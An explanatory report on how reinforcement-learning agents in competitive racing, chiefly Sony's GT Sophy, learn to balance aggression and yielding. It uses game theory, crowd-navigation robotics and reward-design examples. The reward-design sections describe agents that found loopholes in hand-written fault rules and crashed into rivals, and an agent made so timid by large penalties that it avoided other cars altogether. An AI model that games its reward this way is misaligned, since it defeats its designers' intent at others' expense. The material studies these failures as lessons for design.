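# How competing agents learn when to yield and when to press: norms, penalties and opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

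## What does it mean for a competing agent to respect norms?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment and at least some of them learn by trial and error. The agents may cooperate, compete, or do both. Researchers have used this approach to build programs that play board and video games, race cars and drones, and plan manoeuvres in road traffic. When a program competes with people, winning is only part of the task, because people also have views on which ways of winning are acceptable.

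A corner in a motor race shows the difficulty. A driver catches a slower rival on the approach, brakes a little later and pulls to the inside, until the nose of the car is beside the rival's door. Both drivers now need the same strip of road at the apex, the point where a car runs closest to the inside of the bend. If the attacker stays in and the rival turns, the cars touch and one of them may spin. Backing off avoids the collision but may give up a fair chance to pass.

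The *Formula 1 Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026), issued by the FIA, the sport's governing body, give a car overtaking on the inside of a corner a right to room if its front axle is at least level with the other car's mirror before and at the apex. The driver must also have the car under control and be able to finish the move without leaving the track. If all these conditions are met, the defender is responsible for avoiding a collision. The requirement is stricter on the outside, where the overtaking car's front axle must be ahead of the other car's front axle at the apex. A small difference in overlap can therefore change who should give way, and both drivers have to judge it while braking.

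### Learning from reward

Engineers who use reinforcement learning let a program, the agent, act in an environment and score what happens, rather than writing instructions for how to take a corner. At each time step, the agent has a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, calculated by a formula called the reward function. In a race, the state might include the car's speed, the shape of the road ahead and the positions of nearby cars, and the action might be a setting of the pedals and steering wheel. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, and training changes that rule. In the standard account that Murphy gives in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

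Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent's score from this moment, its return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so a quicker route to the same prize scores slightly better. A rough guide to how far ahead the agent looks is 1/(1 − γ) steps. In Murphy's example, steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95 give a horizon of two seconds.

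The agent cannot see its future return, so it learns a value function that estimates the return from a situation, or from a particular action in that situation. In Q-learning, one simple method, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. It then moves its old estimate Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the new state. Over many repetitions, the effect of an outcome reaches the estimates for earlier and earlier states. A crash at the exit of a corner first lowers the value of the moment before the crash, and later that of the braking point that led to it.

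The agent learns only from its reward, so fairness to a rival can influence its policy only if the reward function contains a term that tracks fairness, or if unfair driving already makes the agent lose speed or position.

### Several agents at once

Basic reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment's behaviour does not change while the agent learns, which no longer holds when other agents are learning too. In 1994, Michael Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* adopted a broader model from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition rule under which the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent i has its own reward function, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which also depends on the state and everyone's actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*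 (2026) presents the general-sum form of this model, which does not restrict how the agents' rewards relate, so their objectives may conflict without being exact opposites.

How well a policy does now depends on the other agents' policies too. A late move to the inside works if the other driver sees it coming and leaves room, but it ends in a collision if that driver turns in regardless. Often no single policy is best against every opponent. Littman showed how much results can vary with the opponent, using a simplified version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. He used Q-learning to train a policy against an opponent that moved at random, and the policy won 99.4 per cent of its games against that opponent. It won 26.1 per cent against a simple hand-written player and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it.

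Game theory usually judges a policy by how it performs against its worst-case opponent, a criterion called minimax. Littman's minimax learners held up better against their own challengers, winning 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of games. But Littman noted that the criterion favours conservative play, and it transfers poorly to racing, where a driver who assumed every rival would turn in at every corner would hardly ever attempt a pass.

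An agent's rivals may be learning too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the central difficulty of the field, because each agent is looking for the best response to the others, and that response changes as they adapt.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, is a racing agent that learned to drive in this way. Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, built it with Polyphony Digital, the developer of the Gran Turismo games, and Sony Interactive Entertainment, which supplied the PlayStation consoles for training. Its makers presented the project as a test of learning in domains where agents "must respect imprecisely defined human norms". *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which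 drove in Gran Turismo Sport on the PlayStation 4. Ten times a second, it received the state of its own car, a map of roughly the next six seconds of road, and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars ahead and behind. It then output two numbers, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. Later versions have become a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7, most recently GT Sophy 3.0 in December 2025, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026).

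Inside the agent, one neural network (the actor) holds the policy and another kind (the critic) estimates the future reward of each possible action. The discount factor was 0.9896, which at ten decisions a second gives a horizon of about 96 steps, or just under ten seconds. That is long enough to cover a pass and its immediate aftermath, but short for anything resembling a reputation, because a reward or penalty that arrives a minute after the act carries about 0.2 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

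### Safety limits, written rules and norms

A driver may have to leave a gap alone for different reasons, and an engineer has to handle each one differently. One reason is a physical safety limit, which comes from mechanics and holds whether or not anybody agrees to it. Tyres have limited grip, a car at a given speed needs a certain distance to stop, and two cars do not fit into the width of one. The FIA points out in its guidelines that a car in the middle of a pass cannot simply "disappear".

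A written rule is a text that some authority has enacted, and some written rules include an exact test. The FIA's *Sporting Regulations* (2026) limit speed in the pit lane to 80 km/h and, in practice and qualifying, impose a fine of €100 for each km/h above that, up to €1,000. A car has left the track when no part of it still touches the track. Gran Turismo's software applies a similar test, treating a car as off course once three or more tyres are out of bounds. A program can check such conditions at every step. Other rules are much looser. The FIA regulations also forbid driving "unnecessarily slowly, erratically" or in a potentially dangerous manner, and no sensor can measure whether slow driving is unnecessary.

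A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that others enforce by judgement or sanction, often without an exact written definition. Racing etiquette is largely like this, despite attempts to write it down. Formula 1 has had overtaking guidelines since 2022, which drivers requested to clarify how officials would interpret the rules. They open with a statement that they are guidelines and not regulations, and the FIA (2026) described them as "of no regulatory value" when it published the current version.

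Their short history shows why exact wording is not enough. Under an early version, the driver whose front axle was ahead at the apex more or less had the right to the corner. According to the Motorsport.com explainer *What are F1's driving guidelines and why is everyone talking about them*, drivers found this too easy to exploit, because an attacker could dive in late, or a defender could come off the brakes early, just to have the front axle ahead at the apex. Either driver would pass the test while defeating its purpose. A learning program trained to maximise its score on such a test will tend to find the same trick.

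The expectations also change. Stewards penalised George Russell at the 2024 United States Grand Prix for running Valtteri Bottas off the road during a pass, because the guidelines then required the overtaking driver to leave space at the exit. Drivers argued that this requirement was too prescriptive, and the FIA removed it. At the 2025 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, Oscar Piastri therefore did not have to leave that space when he passed Max Verstappen on the inside. The FIA (2025) calls the guidelines a "living document" and reviews them with the drivers every year. Motorsport.com reported in *FIA reveals tweaks to F1 2026 driver guidelines after Qatar meeting* that the 2026 revision was meant to allow more flexibility and common sense, after complaints that officials had applied the text too rigidly.

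### What stewards do

The stewards are the officials who review incidents and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. In Formula 1 they can choose whether to investigate, and under the FIA's regulations they impose no penalty unless a driver was clearly "wholly or predominantly to blame". Sanctions range from a reprimand through time penalties to disqualification. The stewards start with the positions of the cars at the apex, but also consider how the cars got there, what each driver could reasonably have seen or anticipated, whether anyone tried to avoid the contact, and how much grip the tyres had.

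A driver whose position on the track gives him no right to room can still be free of blame for a collision. At the 2025 Dutch Grand Prix, Carlos Sainz received a penalty after contact with Liam Lawson, and his team, Williams, asked for a review. The stewards still held that Sainz had not met the conditions for a right to room, but they withdrew the penalty because a brief slide by Lawson had caused the contact.

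Like Formula 1, competitive Gran Turismo relies on human stewards. Wurman and colleagues report that a small amount of unintentional contact is common and accepted. The rules on what goes beyond this are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, including how the contact affects the cars immediately afterwards. If they penalise a driver, the game forces that car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track.

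GT Sophy had much less information to work with. The game sent it a flag whenever two cars touched, but the flag didn't show whether anyone deserved a penalty. Alisa Devlic, a research scientist on the project, told Sony AI that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from. The engineers had to approximate the stewards' judgement with penalties in the reward function.

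### Why Go and chess are different

Programs had beaten the best human players of chess and Go well before GT Sophy, without raising concerns about sportsmanship. One reason is that the rules of those games are complete. Software can check whether a move is legal, and no official has to judge whether it was reasonable.

The other reason is the reward structure. Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In these games, a minimax policy guarantees a minimum result that an opponent's mistake cannot reduce. An agent has no such guarantee in racing. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human driver who brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If the agent is following closely and has not allowed for this, it hits the car ahead and the stewards penalise the agent, even though the human made the poorer braking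 choice.

Race positions are zero-sum across the whole field, since every place one driver gains, another loses. But the contest between two cars in a corner stops being zero-sum if they touch, because both can drop behind the rest of the field. Any penalty depends on what the stewards think each driver should have expected, so to avoid one, an agent must leave some margin for other drivers' imprecision.

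### Aggressive, timid, restrained

An agent can leave too little margin or too much. In this report, *aggressive* has a narrower meaning than it does for commentators, who often use it as a compliment. It means taking or holding ground in ways that put others at undue risk or an unfair disadvantage. A hard pass that leaves the rival the room they are owed is not aggressive in this sense, however close it looks. *Timid* means giving way when neither safety nor the norm requires it. *Restraint* means giving up an available advantage because taking it in that situation would be unsafe or unfair.

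These words describe conduct, not motive, and which one applies depends on the situation as well as the control input. Suppose the attacker in the opening scene lifts off the throttle. That is restraint if the car's nose had only reached the rival's rear wheel, but timidity if the front axle was already past the rival's mirror, with the car under control and space to finish the move. Counting collisions doesn't distinguish the two either, since an agent that backs out of every corner may never touch anyone. Peter Wurman, who managed the project, recalled that it was hard to find a configuration in which GT Sophy was confident enough to hold its line and still respectful of its opponents.

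## Why does a fixed level of aggression fail?

Tuning the agent's aggression to a single level, high enough that it holds its line but low enough that it doesn't hit other drivers, may not achieve the balance that Wurman described. A single level gives the agent a fixed risk posture, a tendency to press or yield that does not change with the situation or the opponent. How much the agent gains by pressing depends on how much the other drivers press, so a level that works against one group of opponents can fail against another. Biologists built a simple model of this problem in the 1970s, while trying to explain how animals fight.

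### Hawks and Doves

Animals of the same species often compete for mates or territory without seriously harming each other. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether this restraint could benefit the individual animal as well as the species. They simulated contests between five strategies, awarding 60 points for a win and subtracting 100 for a serious injury. A "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics, while a "Mouse" never used them and ran away from any opponent that did.

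In a population made up almost entirely of Mice, a Hawk averaged 80 points per contest and a Mouse 29. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk lost 19.5 points on average, while a Mouse gained 19.5 because it left early and saved time and energy. Neither strategy was evolutionarily stable, because when nearly everyone followed either one, a rare individual could do better with a different strategy. The stable strategy was conditional. Its followers, the "Retaliators", fought conventionally but answered a dangerous attack in kind.

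Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed a version with only two strategies, which biologists now call the Hawk-Dove game. Two players compete for a prize worth V, and losing a fight costs C. If V = 4 and C = 10, two Hawks that meet will fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves don't fight, and each has an even chance of getting the prize, an average of 2.

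If a share p of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are

Hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

Dove: 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

When only a tenth of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns 3.3 and a Dove 1.8. When four fifths do, a Hawk loses 1.6 and a Dove earns 0.4. The two strategies tie at p = 0.4, which is V/C, with both earning 1.2. If the share of Hawks rises above that level, Doves do better and the share falls again, and the reverse happens below it. The result is the same if every player plays Hawk at random 40 per cent of the time.

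This balance is stable but wasteful. If everyone played Dove, each player would earn 2 instead of 1.2. Two Hawks meet in 16 per cent of encounters at the balance, and their fights account for the whole difference. The random mixture also isn't the best reply to every population, because a player who knows that Hawks are rare does better by always pressing.

The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver's best outcome is to keep going while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The Hawk-Dove payoffs fall in the same order (4, 2, 0 and −3) as long as the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the prize. A driver does best to swerve if the other is certain to keep going, and to keep going if the other is certain to swerve. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken therefore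 has two Nash equilibria in which one driver keeps going and the other swerves, but the game itself doesn't determine which driver does which.

This also gives the best argument for a fixed aggressive posture. If a driver can convince everyone that he never yields, the others should get out of his way. Maynard Smith and Price saw the same logic in animals. In their simulation, the best reply to a Hawk was to retreat at once, so an animal could gain by appearing to be in an uncontrollable rage. But if many animals put on this act, the others gain by calling their bluff. A reputation for recklessness works only while it is believable and rare, and it doesn't help when two drivers who both have one reach the same corner at once.

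### A cue that settles who yields

Suppose both players can see who arrived first, and each is equally likely to be first. They can use arrival order to coordinate through a conditional strategy of pressing if first and yielding if second, even though arriving first doesn't make the prize more valuable or the fight easier to win.

Two players who follow this strategy never fight. Each gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2. An always-Hawk player who meets one of them gets 4 when arriving first but fights when arriving second, averaging 0.5. An always-Dove player gets 2 when arriving first, because both players then yield, and 0 when arriving second, averaging 1. The table gives the average payoff of each strategy against three kinds of opponent.

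| Strategy | Opponents always press | Opponents always yield | Opponents press if first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press (Hawk) | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Always yield (Dove) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Press if first, yield if second | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Yield if first, press if second | −1.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

Once the other players follow the cue, a player does better by following it too than by always pressing or always yielding. A player who always presses is aggressive, in the sense defined earlier, whenever it arrives second, and one who always yields is timid whenever it arrives first. A player who follows the cue presses as often as it yields, and its yielding counts as restraint because it yields only when it arrives second.

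The conditional strategy is not always best, however, since cue-followers do worse than Doves in a population of Hawks and worse than Hawks in a population of Doves. Following the cue helps only when enough others follow it in the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the opposite rule, under which the latecomer presses, is just as stable once everyone has adopted it. A player who follows that rule in a population that favours the first arrival gets −0.5, less than a Hawk or a Dove would get there. A driver who learned to race under a different custom could therefore do worse than one who ignores custom.

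Many cues affect the contest, such as which animal is larger or has more to lose. The obvious convention is for the animal with the advantage to press. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a "paradoxical" convention, in which the weaker animal presses and the stronger retreats, can sometimes be stable too, although they thought it unlikely to occur in nature.

Players can also misread a cue. If each player is independently wrong about who was first in 10 per cent of encounters, both press in 9 per cent of encounters, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.55. With a 20 per cent error rate, it falls to 1.2, no better than ignoring the cue and pressing at random 40 per cent of the time. Maynard Smith and Parker also concluded that unreliable information leads to more fights, because two animals can each decide that they should press. Similarly, two racing drivers may each believe they have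 enough overlap to claim the inside of a corner.

Some players will fake a cue if they lose little by doing so. Maynard Smith and Parker examined animals that look larger than they are, perhaps because of a mane, and found that this bluff spreads if rivals cannot detect it. Formula 1 drivers did something similar when they exploited the early overtaking guidelines.

### Correlated equilibrium

Game theory calls an arrangement like the arrival cue a correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a signal before choosing an action, and nobody can gain by deviating from the action it indicates as long as the others follow their signals. The signals may depend on one another, so players can coordinate without communicating. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green can count on the crossing traffic seeing red. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized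 strategies*, trace the idea to a 1974 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example based on Chicken. The players get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both press. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without a signal, the equilibrium in which both players randomise gives each an average of 4⅔.

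Now suppose a chance device chooses with equal probability between three outcomes: both players yield, only the first presses, or only the second presses. Each player learns only their own instruction. A player told to press knows that the other will yield, so pressing brings 7 and yielding brings 6. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or press, so obeying brings an average of 4 and pressing brings 3.5. Both players therefore do best to obey, and each averages 5.

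The instructions' privacy matters here. A public coin toss to decide who presses would also prevent crashes, but it would give each player only 4.5 on average, because the players would never both yield and collect 6 each. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 4, yielding together brings no such bonus. The two players' payoffs never total more than 4, so the simple arrival cue already achieves the best possible average.

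People tend to follow such signals. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, a mediator recommends an action to each participant, and the vast majority comply, although it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons explains this. Racing drivers in a corner have no mediator, so they have to read the signal from the positions of the cars and rely on the other driver to read it the same way.

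### Always yielding invites exploitation

Players in the Hawk-Dove game meet as strangers, but real opponents can learn what to expect. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested what people do when they discover that a car always gives way. Each participant played 20 rounds of an online game in which they and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side.

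For 18 of the participants, the car followed a cautious policy. It waited when it was farther from the bridge and set out when it was closer, but backed off if the person drove onto the bridge anyway. Sixteen of these people forced it to give way out of turn, and all 16 did so again. One called the car "completely submissive". Only 32 per cent of the group called their own driving fair, so many seem to have recognised the norm and broken it because doing so benefited them.

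Another 37 participants met a car that gave way in the same way but retaliated in the next round. It took the bridge first and crossed so slowly that the person could earn no more than about two cents. If the person respected the right of way in a round, the car cooperated again in the next. Of the 31 people who bullied this car at least once, 14 never did it again (p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups). The car also sounded its horn when someone bullied it and throughout its retaliation, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn. In their comments, participants pointed mainly to the delay.

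Against a person who always made the best reply, the car would have earned the most reward by taking the bridge first every time. Fixed aggression can therefore earn more reward than fairness when the other side reliably gives in, and a designer who rejects it in that case does so because it is unfair.

Retaliation also requires an agent to value what happens in later rounds, which GT Sophy's ten-second horizon largely rules out.

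### The freezing robot

An agent can be too timid even when nobody takes advantage of it. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in *Unfreezing the robot* as the "freezing robot" problem. Many robots that move among people predict where each person will walk, then look for a path that avoids all those places. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the area the robot must avoid keeps growing. In a dense enough crowd, every path looks unsafe, and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour while the people around it walk through without difficulty.

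Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going to walk. The robot chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, which is the path's length plus penalties for collisions. If it treats other people's paths as settled, each additional person takes away free space that the robot can't reopen. In a fixed area, the cost of even the best path therefore rises without limit as the crowd grows. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around them, although they would have let it through.

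The mistake is to assume that people will not react. Pedestrians adjust to each other, each moving a little to open a gap. A planner that ignores this behaves like a Dove that assumes everyone else is a Hawk. The opposite assumption, that everybody will get out of the way, produces a robot that Trautman considered overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

Trautman instead made the robot predict its own path and everyone else's together. The method starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, then reduces the probability of any combination of paths that brings two of them too close at the same moment. For two walkers a distance d apart, the adjustment multiplies the probability by

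1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where h sets how much room they need and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would occupy the same spot, about 0.4 at distance h, and almost 1 at three times that distance. Paths on which both walkers bend slightly remain likely, so the robot can plan to enter a gap that does not exist yet. If a person keeps coming without making room, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

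Trautman tested this approach in a 488-run study in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the most developed version performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. It was cautious, but its reliance on sharp evasive manoeuvres made it unsafe, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

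Expecting people to respond too precisely also causes problems. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, argue that a robot is "too assertive" if it calculates one ideal set of movements and relies on people to follow their part exactly. Their method assigns probabilities to a range of paths for the robot and each pedestrian, then updates these probabilities in turn until they are consistent with one another. The robot can then expect some cooperation while allowing for the chance that a particular person won't cooperate.

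A racing agent that treats every place the car ahead might go as blocked can get stuck behind a slower driver. This is much like stopping to wait for a gap, although a racing car cannot stop in the middle of a corner.

### Fixed posture and fixed trade-off

An agent can change its behaviour without changing its goals. In a Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a fight cost of 10, a player who believes the opponent will press with probability q expects 4 − 7q from pressing and 2 − 2q from yielding. The player should therefore press when q is below 0.4 and yield when it is above. The best action depends on the opponent even though the prize, the cost and the player's trade-off between them stay fixed.

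Trautman's robot works on the same principle. Its penalties for a longer path and for a collision can stay constant while it enters a gap beside one person and goes around another, because it predicts that the two people will behave differently.

A racing agent can vary its aggression even when its penalty weights, which set how much events such as collisions subtract from its reward, are constant. Its value function can give the same late move a high value when the rival has left room and a low value when the rival is already turning in. The agent can learn this difference only if its observations distinguish the two situations and its training has included opponents who behave in both ways. Otherwise it will tend to settle on one level of aggression for both.

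Extreme weights have the same effect. The threshold for pressing in the Hawk-Dove game is V/C, so if the cost of a fight rises from 10 to 400, the player should yield whenever the chance that the opponent will press exceeds 1 per cent, which in practice is nearly always. If the cost falls below 4, the player should always press. With constant weights, the best choice therefore depends on what the opponent is likely to do only when the weights fall within a certain range.

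In *FormulaZero*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) note that racing penalises policies that are safe but conservative. They built autonomous racing cars that adjust their aversion to risk according to how uncertain they are about an opponent's behaviour. Such a car can leave a wide margin around an unfamiliar rival and race more closely once it has seen how that rival drives.

### What the model leaves out

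Maynard Smith and Price warned that real animal conflicts are "vastly more complex" than their simulations, and the same is true of racing. A Hawk-Dove player has two actions, while a driver can brake a little earlier, leave half a metre more room, or start a pass and abandon it. Maynard Smith and Parker also studied a graded contest, in which each animal chooses how much risk of injury to accept before giving up. No single level of risk is stable in that contest either. In their solution, individuals accept different levels, and the average is 1/(1 + C/V), where V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of an injury. The average is about 29 per cent when V is 4 and C is 10, and falls to about 17 per cent if C doubles to 20.

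Players in the basic game also choose only once, whereas drivers learn about each other during the corner. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, two animals fight in rounds, and each round gives some evidence of which is stronger. If the stronger animal wins at least 95 per cent of rounds, the loser of the first round should leave immediately. If it wins only 70 per cent, an animal should persist until it has lost the third round. When to give way depends on how much the contest has revealed so far, and a level of aggression fixed before the race cannot take that into account.

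A player in the Hawk-Dove game knows the value of the prize and how much it could lose in a fight, but a driver has to estimate both, and they change during a race. A place may be worth more on the last lap than on the first. A driver who makes contact may lose nothing, a few seconds or the whole race, depending partly on what the stewards decide afterwards. The rival may also value the same place differently.

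The model also gives both players the same unambiguous cue. GT Sophy's observations included much of the information needed to work out who is ahead at the apex, but nothing in them identified the overlap as what decides who should yield.

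## How should rewards and penalties be set?

GT Sophy's engineers had to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of contact relative to the rewards for driving fast and gaining places. Their first penalty made the agent timid. A later version made it so aggressive that test drivers thought the stewards would disqualify it.

### Rewards for speed and passing

GT Sophy's reward at each step is a weighted sum of several terms. Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand and used a different set for each of the three tracks on which the agent raced. The main term is course progress:

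progress = l′ − l

Here l is the car's position along the track in metres, and l′ is its position one step later. The program measures both along the centre line, but the car does not have to follow it. At 180 km/h, the car covers 5 metres in a tenth of a second and earns 5 points before weighting.

An agent could increase its progress by cutting corners. GT Sophy therefore earns no progress while it is off course, and it receives a penalty equal to the time spent off course multiplied by the square of its speed. It receives a penalty of the same form for touching a wall. Cars go so fast on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, that squaring their speed would have made the off-course penalties enormous, so the engineers used the unsquared speed there.

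Progress alone did not teach the agent to race. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow, which earned large rewards without the risk of a crash. The engineers therefore added a passing bonus:

passing bonus = Σᵢ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)

The symbol Σᵢ means a sum over opponents, and dᵢ is the distance along the track from the agent to opponent i, positive if the opponent is ahead and negative if behind. Only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind count. If an opponent's lead shrinks from 10 metres to 8, the agent gains 2 points, and if the lead grows back to 10, the agent loses them. A full pass, from 40 metres behind the opponent to 20 metres in front, earns 60 points before weighting.

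If the bonus counted only gains, the agent could collect it repeatedly by dropping back and passing the same car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a similar flaw with an agent that moves in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal. The possibility of losing points also gives GT Sophy a reason to defend its place. But the bonus rewards any ground gained, even by pushing a rival off the road, so contact needs a separate penalty.

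### A penalty for every contact

The engineers began with an any-collision penalty, which applied to every contact, whoever caused it. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022) reports that when this agent first raced expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, it sometimes braked because an opponent was nearby, or gave way when one approached. Human rivals who noticed this could have exploited it, much as people bullied the cautious car at the one-lane bridge.

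To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove around the track alone, whether it was racing people or cars controlled by the game.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a successful pass is worth 20 points, while contact costs 100 and ruins the attempt. (These are illustrative numbers, not GT Sophy's weights.) If the chance of contact is q, the agent can expect

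20(1 − q) − 100q = 20 − 120q

from trying to pass, and 0 from staying behind. At q = 0.1 the attempt gains 8 points on average, and at q = 0.3 it loses 16. The agent breaks even at q = 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If the penalty rises to 1,000, the break-even point falls to about 2 per cent, and hardly any pass in close racing is that safe. An agent alone on the track still earns its progress reward, so under a very large penalty it can score best by avoiding the other cars altogether.

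The same arithmetic applies to an agent that is only defending. If a careless rival has a 30 per cent chance of running into it, the agent loses 16 points on average by holding a place worth 20, even though the stewards would blame the rival for a collision.

### Penalties for fault

The engineers then looked for a fault-based penalty, which would apply only to collisions the agent had caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which driver, if any, was to blame for a collision, but they did not have enough examples labelled by people to train it.

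The engineers wrote rules by hand, using the limited data they had and conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but according to MacAlpine and colleagues, each left some way to hit an opponent without being penalized, and the agent learned to use it. For example, a rule that always blamed the car behind would let the car in front swerve across a rival's path without penalty.

In the worked example, a contact excused by the rule carries no penalty, so trying to pass has an expected value of 20(1 − q) points, which is positive unless contact is certain. If the contact also pushes the rival aside and completes the pass, the agent earns the full 20 points however likely contact is.

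The problem became urgent just over a week before the agent's first public race in July 2021. In an internal test against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the agents crashed into opponents to get them out of the way and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. Wurman and colleagues report that when they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

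A rule can assign blame correctly in nearly all the accidents that people have and still fail in a few situations, which an agent learns to seek out because the rule fails there. More labelled data might not have solved this, since a classifier trained on human accidents could also misjudge the unfamiliar kinds of contact that an agent discovers.

Knox and colleagues object to calling such behaviour "reward hacking", because the term implies that the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward function. To find the flaw, they suggest that the designer take a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour, imagine the smallest change that would remove it, and calculate the total reward for both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

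A designer can also write part of the idea of fault into the rules that a planning program must obey. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) requires the car behind to keep a larger safety margin and limits lane changes on straights.

### Combining the two

In the last week before the July race, GT Sophy's engineers changed to a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for especially bad contact. The complete design has three terms, each with its own weight:

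any-collision penalty = −1 if the agent is touching at least one car, otherwise 0

rear-end penalty = −Σᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖², summed over cars that the agent is touching and that are ahead of it

unsporting-collision penalty = −1 if the contact meets the description below, otherwise 0

In the rear-end term, v is the agent's velocity and vᵢ is the other car's, so ‖v − vᵢ‖ is their relative speed. Because this speed is squared, hitting a car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second is penalised four times as heavily as hitting it at 5. The engineers singled out rear-end contact because it often made the other driver lose control and led to penalties from the stewards. Very large penalties from the squared term made training the value function unstable, so the engineers had to limit how far a single update could change the network.

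The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at Sarthe, where training the agent to avoid collisions was particularly hard. Simply raising the any-collision penalty there had produced "very timid agent behaviour". The agent received the unsporting-collision penalty if it ran into the back or side of an opponent on a straight. It also received the penalty for any collision in a curve, unless an opponent caused the collision by hitting it from behind. The table shows how the three terms combine.

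| Type of contact at Sarthe | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hits the car ahead on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent sideswipes a car on a straight | Yes | Only if the other car is ahead | Yes |
| Cars touch side by side in a curve | Yes | Only if the other car is ahead | Yes |
| Opponent hits the agent from behind | Yes | No | No |

These rules only approximate fault. If a rival turns in on the agent in the middle of a corner, the agent receives the unsporting-collision penalty even if it had a right to room. It can also receive the rear-end penalty when an opponent brakes without warning. These errors mostly make the agent more cautious, whereas the loopholes in the earlier rules made it more aggressive.

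The worked example shows what the combination achieves. Suppose any contact costs 10 points and contact that the agent probably caused costs a further 90. An attack with a 30 per cent chance of running into the car ahead still loses 16 points on average, so the agent should back off. If it is defending its place and has a 30 per cent chance of being hit from behind, it can now expect

20 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = 11

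points from holding its line. Under the flat penalty of 100, it would have lost 16 and should have yielded. The risk of contact is the same in both situations, but the agent now presses in one and yields in the other.

The small penalty also limits how much an agent can gain from a loophole in the fault rules. It applies at every step in which the game registers contact, ten times a second, so in this example a half-second shove would lose the agent 50 points, more than the pass is worth, even if the fault rules excused it. The exact weight of the penalty matters because an agent would still gain more than it lost from a very brief bump that won the place.

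### Why the same kind of penalty stopped causing timidity

The final design still penalized the agent for every contact, as the timid early version had. MacAlpine and colleagues explain that the penalty no longer had the same effect because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and trained against a better set of opponents.

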